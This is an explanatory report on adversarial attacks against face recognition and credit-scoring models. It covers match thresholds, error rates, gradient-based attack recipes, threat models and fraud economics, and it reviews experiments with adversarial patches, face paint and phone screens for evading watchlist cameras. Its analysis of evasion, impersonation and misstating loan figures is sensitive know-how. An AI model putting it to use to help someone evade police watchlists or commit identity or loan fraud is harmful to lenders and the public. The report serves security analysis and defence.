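# Security risks of adversarial inputs in identity checks and credit scoring

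## How do face recognition and credit scoring reach a decision, and what is an adversarial input?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and decides whether they show the same person. Credit scoring software uses an applicant's financial record to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan. Border agencies, police forces and banks rely on such software to make decisions about people they don't know, and some of its mistakes help criminals. An airport's face recognition system may fail to match a known terrorist to the list of wanted people, or a lender's model may approve a fraudster who does not intend to repay. These mistakes can happen by accident, but someone can also cause them deliberately by designing an input to produce them. Such an input is called an adversarial input, although most research papers use the term "adversarial example".

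### From a face to a decision

A face recognition system processes a photograph in a fixed series of steps, described in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026). A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and shifts and scales the picture so that they fall in standard positions. Adding alignment to FaceNet, an early Google system, raised its accuracy on a standard test of photo pairs from 98.87% to 99.63%, eliminating about two thirds of the errors.

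A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face. (A neural network is a large mathematical function whose settings its developers fit to example data, here often millions of photographs.) Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photos together and pushes those of different people apart. To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their embeddings a and b, commonly the cosine of the angle between them:

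s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If the score reaches the match threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. The system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy, according to Grother (2026) in *Face Recognition*. Patrick Grother works at NIST, the US standards institute, which tests face recognition algorithms from developers around the world.

The same face recognition technology is used for both verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison to check whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a bank compares a selfie with a passport photo. Identification is a one-to-many search to check whether a person is anyone on a list. A list of the stored faces of wanted people is called a watchlist.

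*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) further divides identification by whether the operator expects to find people in the database. At an aircraft gate, the operator expects to find each traveller, and honest travellers want the system to find them. When a casino screens for problem gamblers at the door, or a system checks faces against a terrorist watchlist, the operator expects most people to be absent from the database, and those in it would rather stay unnoticed.

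### Two errors and one threshold

Verification can fail in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of one person that score below it.

In an invented example, five same-person comparisons score 0.45, 0.62, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.85, and five different-person comparisons score 0.10, 0.18, 0.27, 0.39 and 0.52. Real tests use millions of pairs but involve the same trade-off.

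| Match threshold | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.65 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because the two groups of scores overlap. A very high threshold drives false matches towards zero but false non-matches towards 100%, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). Better algorithms shrink the overlap, which is now small. In NIST's one-to-one test, an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked just above the middle of more than 350 entries. It missed 1.08% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

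Identification has its own pair of rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not on the list that nevertheless return someone. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people who are on the list that fail to find them. A search of N stored faces amounts to N comparisons, each with its own small chance of a false match, so

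FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR while that product is small. Grother works through a casino with 500 known cheats on file and an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is then 1 in 2,000, and 10,000 visitors a day produce five false alerts. Staff can cope with five. But take a border agency with 50,000 wanted faces and 100,000 travellers a day (invented figures again), and the same algorithm would raise nearly 4,900 false alerts daily. The usual remedy is a higher threshold, although Grother adds that some algorithms hold their FPIR roughly steady as the list grows.

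Raising the threshold makes the system miss more true matches. Grother and colleagues simulated airport searches with the FPIR fixed at about 1 in 3,333. With one stored photo per person, the most accurate algorithm on lists of 420 people missed 0.13% of travellers. On lists of 42,000 it missed 0.61%. These 2021 figures are for cooperative travellers facing a camera, so they are a poor guide to how often a system would miss someone looking down in a crowd.

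Some searches use no threshold. In what Grother calls investigation, the system returns a fixed number of the best-scoring candidates, say eight, however low their scores, and a human examiner reviews them. To evade such a search, a person has to rank outside the top eight, and a low score alone does not guarantee that.

### From a loan application to a decision

A credit model starts from features, which are individual facts about an applicant. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) lists income, employment and repayment history as traditional features, and describes how lenders now add transaction records and traces of online behaviour. The model combines these features into one number, which may be a score (higher is better) or an estimated probability of default (the chance that the borrower will fail to repay).

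Logistic regression, a long-established method, shows the mechanics. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model uses z = −4 + 3 × (debt ratio) + 0.6 × (number of late payments), where the weights are made up for illustration. An applicant who spends half of their income on debt (a ratio of 0.5) and has two late payments gets z = −1.3, which is a default probability of about 21%. If the lender's cut-off is 15%, the model refuses the loan. If the debt ratio were 0.35 instead, the probability would be 14.8% and the model would approve the loan.

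The cut-off in credit scoring serves the same purpose as the match threshold in face recognition. If a lender accepts higher probabilities of default, it makes more bad loans, but if it accepts only lower ones, it turns away more people who would have paid. Many lenders have moved from simple formulas to models that capture interactions among many features. Bauer and colleagues expect these models to predict better in most real credit markets, but warn that their predictions may be sensitive to small changes in the input data.

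Lenders and regulators already have a use for that sensitivity in counterfactual explanations, which tell a refused applicant what small change would have reversed the decision. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, an applicant called Bob scores 640, too low for a loan. Software generates several altered versions of his profile that all score above 700. In one, he earns 60,000 a year instead of 40,000, and in another he uses 30% of his available credit instead of 85%. An honest applicant can treat these changes as advice, but a dishonest one can use them to choose which figures to misstate. The search that produces them is mathematically almost the same as an attack.

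### A formal definition

Write x for an ordinary input, f(x) for the system's decision about it, and δ (delta) for the perturbation, the change that someone makes to x. Finding an adversarial input then means solving this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ ∈ A

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and A is the set of inputs the attacker may use. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer t replaces the first condition with f(x + δ) = t.

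Most disagreements over how realistic an attack is concern A and how to measure the size of a change. For a digital photo, researchers often cap the change to any single pixel so that a human viewer notices nothing. Kilany and Mahfouz include this invisibility in their definition. Invisibility is a suitable requirement for a passport photo that an official will inspect, but not for a loan application, since nobody compares the form with an "original". The changed figures in an application have to be plausible and consistent with one another, and the number of altered fields is a more natural measure of size than the amount by which each one changes.

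Face recognition decides by comparing a similarity score with a threshold, so an attacker tries to change that score. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be recognised as a particular other person by raising the score against that person's photo to the threshold. In evasion, the attacker tries not to be recognised as themselves by lowering the score against their own stored photos below the threshold, preferably without matching anyone else on the list. Impersonation is generally harder because the embedding has to be close to one given point, whereas an evader's embedding can be almost anywhere else.

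An operator who raises the threshold to spare travellers false alerts also makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. For a same-person pair that scores 0.78 in the table above, an evader has to lower the score by more than 0.28 to fall below a threshold of 0.50, but only by more than 0.13 to fall below 0.65.

### How an attacker finds the change

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal settings, and can calculate its gradient. The gradient shows how fast, and in which direction, the model's output would change if each number in the input rose slightly. The attacker uses it to adjust the input so that the model's error grows, whereas developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's settings so that its error shrinks.

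Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-line recipe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model with settings θ is about input x when the right answer is y. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel, up or down. The attack then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε (epsilon) in the direction that makes the model more wrong. For a face system, the attacker can replace the loss with the similarity score and change the pixels to raise the score to impersonate someone or lower it to evade recognition.

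According to the 2014 paper, changes too small to see can affect a network's output because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. If a score adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, then shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score raises it by 1. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out and typically moves the score by about 0.01. This is why a system can handle a grainy photo correctly and still fail on a cleaner-looking one that somebody has tuned. It also suggests that credit models differ from image models, because an application with ten or twenty fields doesn't allow thousands of small changes to add up.

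In an early test, one image classifier, a maxout network, misclassified 89.4% of the paper's adversarial inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The network sorted images of handwritten digits, a much simpler task than telling faces apart, and the test involved no camera or match threshold.

The fast method takes a single, crude step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner, stresses that it is designed for speed and does not look for the smallest change. A refinement by Kurakin and colleagues takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and trims the total change whenever it exceeds the limit ε. Projected gradient descent, now a standard benchmark in robustness research, works in essentially the same way, often from a random starting point. These methods solve a slightly different problem from the one in the formal definition.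 In the version given in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker fixes a maximum change in advance, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and looks for the most damaging input within that limit.

Vendors rarely publish their models, so outsiders usually face the black-box case, in which they see at most the system's answers. An attacker can still query the system repeatedly, changing the input a little each time and keeping the changes that improve the answer. If the system returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the score changes. The simplest method takes one query per input value, which means 37,632 queries for a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels but only about ten for a form with ten numeric fields. Better methods need far fewer queries for images. A yes-or-no answer reveals less per query than a score. The counterfactual software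 that produced the alternative Bobs can also work by queries, using only the model's predictions.

The other way is transfer, in which the attacker builds an adversarial input on a different model that they can inspect and hopes it also fools the target. Success depends on how similar the two models are and on what happens to the image between the attacker's computer and the target, so Kilany and Mahfouz's claim that transfer is highly likely to succeed is too broad as a general rule. A mathematically possible attack may also require knowledge or resources that a real offender lacks.

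### Adversarial inputs, ordinary errors and poisoned data

Face recognition makes many mistakes even without an attacker. Grother lists very poor images, long gaps between photos, childhood growth, injury and twins among the remaining causes. Error rates also vary by group. At a single threshold, one 2023 algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

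Ordinary error rates describe people who are not trying to cause an error. A false match rate of one in a million means that a random stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of passing as someone else. That figure does not apply to a person who has searched for an input that works. Grother says that a face search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed "100% of the time", but only under several conditions, including that nobody has manipulated the image. The distinction between ordinary errors and attacks is not always sharp, since a man who travels on his lookalike's passport exploits an ordinary weakness on purpose without crafting any input.

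In a poisoning attack, the attacker slips false examples into the training data so that the finished model is faulty. An adversarial input is used later, on the finished model, and does not change it.

A harmful error can put a score on either side of the threshold. A watchlist search that misses a terrorist is a false negative identification, and an adversarial input that causes one is an evasion attack. An impostor who passes a bank's selfie check produces a false match. A loan to a fraudster is a false negative if the model is meant to detect default, because it put the probability of default below the cut-off when it should have been above.

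A system can also make the reverse error and match an innocent person to a wanted one. This is called a false positive identification, and it can happen without an attacker. Grother cites the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face searches, and the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that a system at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid produced thousands of false positives. Such cases give operators good reason to raise their match thresholds, but the higher the threshold, the less a wanted person has to change their face to avoid a match.

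## Who would attack these systems, and what can they know and change?

A fraudster opening bank accounts from a laptop and a wanted man walking through an airport both want a face recognition system to make a mistake, but they have very different means of causing one. Security researchers describe such differences in a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker. For face and credit checks, the threat model should cover what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, which parts of the input they control, how many tries they get, what each try costs, what success is worth to them and how likely they are to be caught.

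A success rate measured under one threat model can be misleading under another. *StyleAT* (2026), a paper on defending face recognition, assumes an attacker who edits a digital image and submits it electronically. In the strongest version, the attacker has full knowledge of both the model and its defence. Anything worn in front of a camera is out of scope. Assuming digital edits is a sensible way to stress-test a defence, since editing an image directly gives an attacker more freedom than make-up or a change of pose, and the paper treats such edits as an upper bound on what physical changes could achieve. But the same results would overstate the chances of someone in a crowd, who can't edit the picture after the camera has taken it.

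### Where the NIST taxonomy fits badly

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard vocabulary. It classifies attacks on predictive models by stage (training or use) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation) or extract private information. The six capabilities include controlling the training data, controlling the inputs at the time of use, and sending queries. Knowledge ranges from full (white-box) to minimal (black-box). Cases in between are "gray-box", such as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its internal settings. In these terms, an adversarial face or loan application is an integrity violation at the time of use, by someone who controls the input and may be able to query the model.

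NIST calls such an attack "evasion", whatever the attacker wants. The term therefore covers both a wanted man hiding from a watchlist, who needs the system to miss a true match, and an impostor posing as a bank customer, who needs it to accept a false one. A higher match threshold helps the wanted man and hinders the impostor.

Face recognition also has a stage that the taxonomy lacks. Between training the model and using it, somebody stores a reference photo, which an attacker can alter without changing the training data or the face shown to the camera. Older diagrams of biometric systems include this stage. *Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023) reproduces one from a 2016 international standard with nine points of attack, including the camera, the stored reference, the comparison score and the final decision. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks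 on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of machine learning but awkward for remote onboarding (opening an account from a phone or computer with a photographed identity document and a selfie). There, an attacker can replace the camera's images with false ones in the data stream. This is called an injection attack, and it is awkward to classify because it is partly a computer break-in and partly an attack on the model.

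The taxonomy's most serious gap for identity and credit checks is that it does not classify attacks by cost, gain or capture. It discusses the number of queries, but on a scale that suits cloud services. Vassilev and colleagues describe fewer than 1,000 queries as relatively few, whereas a bank's app may lock after five failures. The industry has begun to develop its own terms. In September 2026, the identity-checking company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a separate taxonomy of selfie fraud, according to Singal (2026) in *Beyond 'deepfake'*.

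### Four settings compared

Maple and colleagues list seven kinds of attacker, from thrill-seekers to nation-states. Most of the attackers relevant to identity checks and credit scoring are wanted people, terrorists, or criminals seeking money. Occasionally they are state agents, and states can also hire criminals to act for them.

| | Camera searching a crowd against a watchlist | Staffed or automated border gate | Remote onboarding | Online loan application |
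|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Wanted criminal or terrorist | Traveller with someone else's passport, state agent | Fraud ring | Fraudster, or applicant who exaggerates |
| Goal | Evasion | Usually impersonation | Impersonation, or acceptance of an invented identity | Approval of a loan the model should refuse |
| Knowledge | Little, and no sight of the result | Little beyond whether the gate opens | Accept or reject, sometimes the supplier's name | The decision, often with reasons |
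| Control over the input | Own face, clothing and pose | Own face, sometimes the passport photo | The selfie, the document image and the device | Figures that the lender does not verify |
| Tries | One per pass, without feedback | One or two per journey | Several per identity, with many identities | Several, spread over lenders |
| Cost of a try | Little money | Travel and a document | From a few dollars | Almost nothing for small changes, more for forged papers |
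| Gain | Continued freedom, or a completed attack | Entry to the country | An account to steal or launder money with | The loan |
| Risk of capture | High if an alert brings officers | High | Low | Low to moderate, since money has to reach an account |

Persona's data on fraudulent selfies support much of the onboarding column. The entries for cameras and gates are inferences from how they work, because good data on the people who try to defeat these checks are hard to find.

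How strange an input can look depends on whether anybody is watching. An officer at a border desk would notice a printed photo held up to the camera, but visible tampering may not matter at an unattended access control system, as Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*. The industry professionals they surveyed considered visible attacks that are cheap and easy to carry out a greater threat than sophisticated invisible ones. The survey was not a neutral test, because it accompanied a cheap, visible attack that the researchers had designed themselves, but the answer is plausible.

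A loan applicant can change only some of the data that a credit model uses. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies of attacks on models that work on tables of data, distinguishes values that an attacker can't alter, such as a date of birth, from mutable features, which an applicant can change or misstate. The changed record must also obey domain constraints, the rules that hold for every valid record. For example, if total debt is the sum of mortgage and card debt, an applicant who lowers only the total submits figures that visibly don't add up. Researchers largely decide how many features count as mutable, and counting more of them makes the model look weaker.

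### Why a phone check allows repeated tries

Banks that check identity through a phone app have to allow retries, because honest customers' selfies can fail when the light is poor or the face is covered, and rejecting people after one bad picture would lose business. Attackers can retry too, and they lose little more than time when they are rejected. They can change the image and try again, and if the app locks, they can start over with another identity, phone or bank. Persona (2026) describes fraud rings that use bots or AI to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks in the hope that one succeeds.

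A traveller rejected at an automated border gate is still in a controlled area, where an officer normally examines both the traveller and the passport. The gate may allow a second look into the camera, but the traveller can't go home, adjust the disguise and come back an hour later as somebody else. An automated gate therefore limits repeated attempts much as a staffed desk does, provided that an officer is close by.

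If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula used for false alerts in a watchlist search.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 30 tries from a phone has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 1% for an attacker who gets a single try at a gate. This calculation assumes that tries are independent. Real tries are not, because the same photo gets much the same score each time, so the 26% is only approximate even for an attacker who varies the input.

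Repetition works against an evader. Someone with a 90% chance of passing a watchlist camera unrecognised has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. An evader who passes unchallenged also can't tell whether the system missed him or officers are already following him.

### What leaks knowledge to attackers

An attacker can learn a good deal about a vendor's model even when the vendor keeps it secret. Open-source face matchers are free to download, so an attacker can build an adversarial input on one of them and rely on it to transfer to the vendor's model. If the vendor developed its product from the same public model, the attack is close to white-box, even though it looks black-box from outside.

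Commercial interfaces can reveal more than a bank's app, because many return a similarity score instead of only a yes or no. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, consider an attacker who has no inside knowledge, no photo of the victim and between 5 and 30 accept-or-reject tries. In theory, this attacker's chance per try is no better than the false match rate, which is the chance that the system accepts a random stranger. "Master faces" were meant to beat those odds. Face embeddings are not spread evenly, so some faces lie close to those of many people, and a well-chosen set of them matches more people than a random set does. Follow-up studies found that master faces did not work against modern systems under realistic conditions.

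Paik and Hwang revived it by assuming that the attacker buys access to the same commercial service as the target and queries it with their own pictures. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the attack succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as a stranger's attempt, for at most $100 in fees. Thirty tries at that setting give a stranger about a 0.03% chance of getting into any one account, and even a 9.5-fold increase leaves the chance under 0.3%. At a looser setting of 1 in 10,000, where the largest increase was 8.17-fold, the chance could reach about 2.5%. A fraud ring that tried 1,000 accounts might then get into about two dozen. The target in this threat model only compares faces, so a liveness check (a test that a real person is present at the camera) would be a further obstacle.

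The attacker also has to know which service to buy, and this information is often public. Privacy rules sometimes require a company to disclose who processes its customers' facial data, and suppliers name some of their clients. Lenders reveal comparable information when they explain why they refused an application.

An insider may need none of this. A developer with access to the live system could query it quietly and read the scores, and an employee could pass on the match threshold. Maple and colleagues call insiders particularly dangerous because they already have access to protected systems. Paik and Hwang, however, write that insider access to scores is often unrealistic under the operating assumptions in NIST and international standards. Ruling out such access is a fair simplification when testing a matcher, but a large bank or border agency has too many staff and contractors to rely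 on it.

### When does an attack pay?

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that for tabular data, where invisibility hardly matters, the right limit to put on the attacker is cost. They define the utility u of a successful attack as its gain g minus the cost c of the changes:

u = g − c

An attacker who can query the model first goes ahead only with an input that works and pays enough. Many offenders, however, have to spend the money before they know the result. Their expected profit is p × g − c, where p is the probability of success, g is the gain and c is the cost, so an attack is rational if p × g exceeds c.

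Suppose a fraudster applies for a loan of 5,000 with no intention of repaying it, and each attempt costs 100. The fraudster breaks even at a success rate of 100 / 5,000, or 2%. At 10%, the fraudster gains an average of 0.10 × 5,000 − 100 = 400 per attempt, and at 1% the fraudster loses an average of 50. A lender that cuts the success rate from 10% to 5% halves its losses per attempt, but the fraudster still gains an average of 150 and so has a financial reason to continue.

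Kireev and colleagues suggest including the risk of detection by subtracting its expected cost from the gain. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of arrest, and the fraudster counts an arrest as a loss of 20,000, the expected gain per attempt falls by another 200 and the break-even success rate rises from 2% to 6%.

Attackers can buy identities cheaply. Persona cites marketplaces that sold packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Web fraud enters a new age*, reports prices from $200 for a complete invented identity. If these were the only costs, an attacker applying for $5,000 loans would break even when 0.24% of attempts succeeded at the $12 price, or 4% at the $200 price.

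Attackers seem to use simple methods unless the target is valuable. Among more than 27 million fraudulent selfies that Persona analysed from early 2026, 86.2% were presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a photo, a mask or another screen. Persona tends to see high-quality AI selfies and injection attacks when the target is valuable. These are a vendor's own figures, and they include only attempts that failed its checks. They leave out the fraud that got through, which was probably more skilful.

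A defender has to guess the attacker's costs and gains. For a set of home loan applications, Kireev and colleagues assumed costs such as $0.10 to change the hour of the application, $1,000 for something like a fake diploma and $10,000 for each step increase in an outside agency's credit score. They counted the whole loan as the attacker's gain, which fits a borrower who plans to disappear but is too high for one who exaggerates their income and then repays. A lower bound on the costs is enough, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one who has to pay more, so overestimating the costs is more dangerous than underestimating them.

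### When one success is enough

The calculation suits someone who repeats a crime and depends on the average return. A fraudster who succeeds once in ten tries can still make a profit, and a lender can cover a certain amount of fraud through its interest rates. A terrorist may need only one success, such as a single border crossing, so there are no repeated attempts to average over. The gain also has no sensible price, and someone who expects to die in an attack may not fear prison.

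Suppose a group sends ten people through a border gate, each with a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, even though on average nine fail, a rate that would ruin most criminal businesses. (This again assumes independence; in practice the first arrest would alert the officers.) A border agency therefore has to make even one success unlikely, not just make attacks unprofitable, and how unlikely depends on the harm one missed person could do. Maple and colleagues rate terrorists as low in both technical skill and severity. That may be fair for cybercrime, but the severity of an attack at an airport depends little on technical skill.

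The risk of capture can still influence such people, but it may only change their route, because a wanted person who doubts that a disguise will work can avoid the camera.

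## Can a wanted person avoid being recognised?

To get past a watchlist camera, a wanted person has to keep the similarity score between their live face and their stored photo below the match threshold. If e(x) is the embedding of the live face, e(r) that of the stored photo and τ (tau) the threshold, the evader needs a perturbation δ for which

s(e(x + δ), e(r)) < τ

Avoiding recognition is easier than impersonation, which requires a match with one particular victim. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) trained a network to produce patterned patches for evasion and impersonation. For impersonation, the network had two goals: to move the embedding towards the victim's and to move it away from the wearer's own. For evasion, they kept only the second goal, and they report that training was faster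 and the attack worked better.

If a system's false match rate is one in a million, a wanted person can avoid being recognised by looking like almost any stranger. The altered face could match someone else on the watchlist, but if it is no more likely to do so than a stranger's face, the chance is only about 1% on a list of 10,000.

### What a disguise has to survive

Someone walking through a station controls only what is on their face, and a perturbation tuned pixel by pixel rarely survives the steps between the face and the model. A printed pattern comes out with some of its colours wrong, and its appearance changes as the head turns or a shadow falls across it. The camera's software then sharpens and compresses the picture. Finally, the system shrinks the face, to 112 by 112 pixels in several widely used open models, which removes fine detail.

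Researchers therefore design the pattern for many simulated conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation. In each round, software applies random changes of angle, size, brightness and blur to a picture of the disguised face, and then adjusts the pattern to lower the average score:

minimise over δ: E_c [ s(e(c(x + δ)), e(r)) ]

Here c is one random set of conditions and E_c is the average over all of them. Suppose the match threshold is 0.50 and two patterns produce these scores in five conditions (the numbers are invented):

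| | Scores in five conditions | Average | Evades in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern tuned to one condition | 0.10, 0.62, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.56 | 1 of 5 |
| Pattern tuned to the average | 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, 0.49, 0.53 | 0.48 | 4 of 5 |

The second pattern never does anything spectacular, but it works in most of the conditions that a camera might meet.

Patterns that remain effective tend to be large and bold, and making them less conspicuous weakens them. Claudel and colleagues digitally pasted patches onto whole-body pictures of pedestrians and tested them on a model they had not used to design the patches. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a search ranks a person's other pictures near the top. An unrestricted patch cut it from 72% to 0.4%, but a patch made to look natural cut it only to 43%.

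### Glasses, hats, patches and paint

Wearable patterns go back to 2016, when Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that evaded recognition with up to 97% success, according to Claudel and colleagues. In 2019 Stepan Komkov and Aleksandr Petiushko presented AdvHat, a printed sticker worn on a hat. It targeted ArcFace, an open face recognition model that researchers still use as a standard test for attacks. A patterned fabric mask from 2021 lowered ArcFace's average similarity score by 0.554. Recognition models have improved a lot since the eyeglass frames were tested, so the 97% figure does not show how well such frames would work today.

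Three newer experiments tested patterns on real people. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk, Petiushko and colleagues, 2025) uses a printed patch worn on the forehead. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), which the Luxembourg Army helped fund, uses patterns painted on the face. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns displayed on a smartphone that the volunteer holds in front of part of the face.

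| | Forehead patch | Face paint | Phone screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Kaznacheev and colleagues | Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Leonenkova and colleagues |
| People | 10, filmed walking towards a camera | 20, in 1,120 photos | 5, in 125 trials per method |
| Target | ArcFace and FaceNet | Ten open models | A commercial camera, model unknown |
| Comparison | One-to-many, in two public face databases with the participants added | One-to-one | The camera names a person; number of stored faces not given |
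| Match threshold | No value given; a frame seems to count as wrong if a stranger outscores the wearer | Set for each model on photos of the unpainted faces | The camera's own, not given |
| Result | 63–72% of frames wrong on ArcFace, 92–99% on FaceNet | Recognition fell from 99.5% to 80.2% | Right person not named in 48–56% of trials |

Kaznacheev and colleagues designed their patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores, over 10,000 to 20,000 queries. In one-to-one tests on digital photos, it pushed 81% of same-person pairs below the threshold on one photo collection and 69% on another. FaceNet, which they had not used in the design, failed on 86% and 87%. Much of this apparent transfer probably comes from the weakness of FaceNet, which dates from 2015 and is easy to disrupt. In a control test, a piece of another person's forehead, pasted on without any optimisation, defeated FaceNet in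 68% of pairs on the first collection, but ArcFace in only 5.7%.

The face paint experiment shows the same split between models. Two versions of FaceNet recognised only 49% and 55% of the painted pairs, while five of the other models still recognised more than 90%. Three of those five use transformers, a newer type of network. The design mattered more than the paint itself, since a random pattern lowered the average recognition rate only to 94.9%.

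Borsukiewicz and colleagues had also tested the same pattern in simulation, using an image generator to add it to existing photos. The average recognition rate there fell to 26%, a miss rate of 74%, compared with about 20% on real skin. This gap is a good reason to distrust evasion rates from experiments done only in simulation. The simulation did, however, rank the patterns in the right order.

On the other hand, the real-skin test made recognition easy. The researchers photographed each participant on a single day, in even light, and set the thresholds on a small group of people whom the models could tell apart almost perfectly. The paint moved the scores well towards the threshold but often not across it. Several participants couldn't unlock their own phones while painted, and the researchers suspect that phones use a stricter threshold. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent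 with the scores and suggests that a system tuned to avoid false matches would have missed more than 20%.

Only Leonenkova and colleagues attacked a commercial camera. They built their patterns using three open models and relied on the patterns transferring to the camera. Older patterns shown on the same phone succeeded in 24–28% of trials, and the new ones did about twice as well. But the 125 trials covered only five faces, so they are closer to five independent observations than to 125. The researchers mention that the camera still recognised people when the phone showed a blank screen or a random pattern, but they give no figures, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the phone covering part of the face.

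They also tested Face++, a commercial recognition service, but reported only average similarity scores. Their own patterns scored 0.755 and 0.777, slightly below the 0.784 to 0.804 for the older ones. Without the service's match threshold, these scores do not show whether any attempt would have succeeded.

### How often do cameras miss people who do nothing?

Any disguise has to be judged against how often systems miss undisguised faces, which is very rarely when the photos are good stills. An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people in NIST's one-to-many test, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of border systems, says that its errors in NIST's visa and border test fell by more than 40% between its 2025 and 2026 entries. NIST warned in 2020 that its low error rates came mostly from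 photos that an attendant took of cooperative people.

People are harder to recognise when they are moving, but less so than they used to be. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, ran 31 algorithms on footage from places such as a boarding gate, a sports arena and an airport-style concourse, with between 480 and 48,000 people on file. In five of the six sets of footage, the best algorithms missed between 0% and 5% of people, down from between 9% and 45% in 2015. In the sixth set, television news clips in which people often have their heads turned far to the side, the best algorithm still missed 20%.

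Recognition is harder still on the street. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, included their photos in a watchlist of 180,000. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system recognised them on 89% of passes. A person who makes no effort to avoid recognition therefore has about a one in nine chance of going unrecognised on each pass. The recognition rate varied with the place and day, from 84% on Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

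Some of the volunteers wore sunhats and sunglasses because the days were bright, so the 89% already includes people wearing them. Small coverings do little against a good model. In tests by Kaznacheev and colleagues, a plain grey rectangle on the forehead defeated ArcFace in only 2.3% of pairs. Participants in the face paint experiment were slightly easier to recognise with their glasses on.

Looking away is probably more effective, as the news footage suggests, because even a good algorithm can't match a face the camera never captures properly. But good figures are lacking for people who do it deliberately. NIST left evasion out of its video test, and the National Physical Laboratory asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that in most situations covering the face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity than their paint.

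An adversarial pattern therefore makes sense mainly where a covered face is forbidden or would attract attention, but a painted face attracts attention too. Kaznacheev and colleagues concede that people would probably notice their patch in many real settings. None of the three experiments compared its pattern with an ordinary mask or scarf, the comparison most relevant to a wanted person.

### One camera or several

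Laboratory results often count frames or single photos, but a watchlist system needs to recognise a person only once. In NIST's video test, a person counts as found if any stretch of the footage produces a score above the threshold. The participants in the forehead patch experiment appeared in 60-second videos, which would be 1,500 frames at 25 frames a second. Even if ArcFace got 72% of them wrong, it got more than 400 right, so the 72% error rate does not mean a 72% chance of escape. Some of the correct matches might still have scored too low to trigger an alert, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real system would have caught the wearer.

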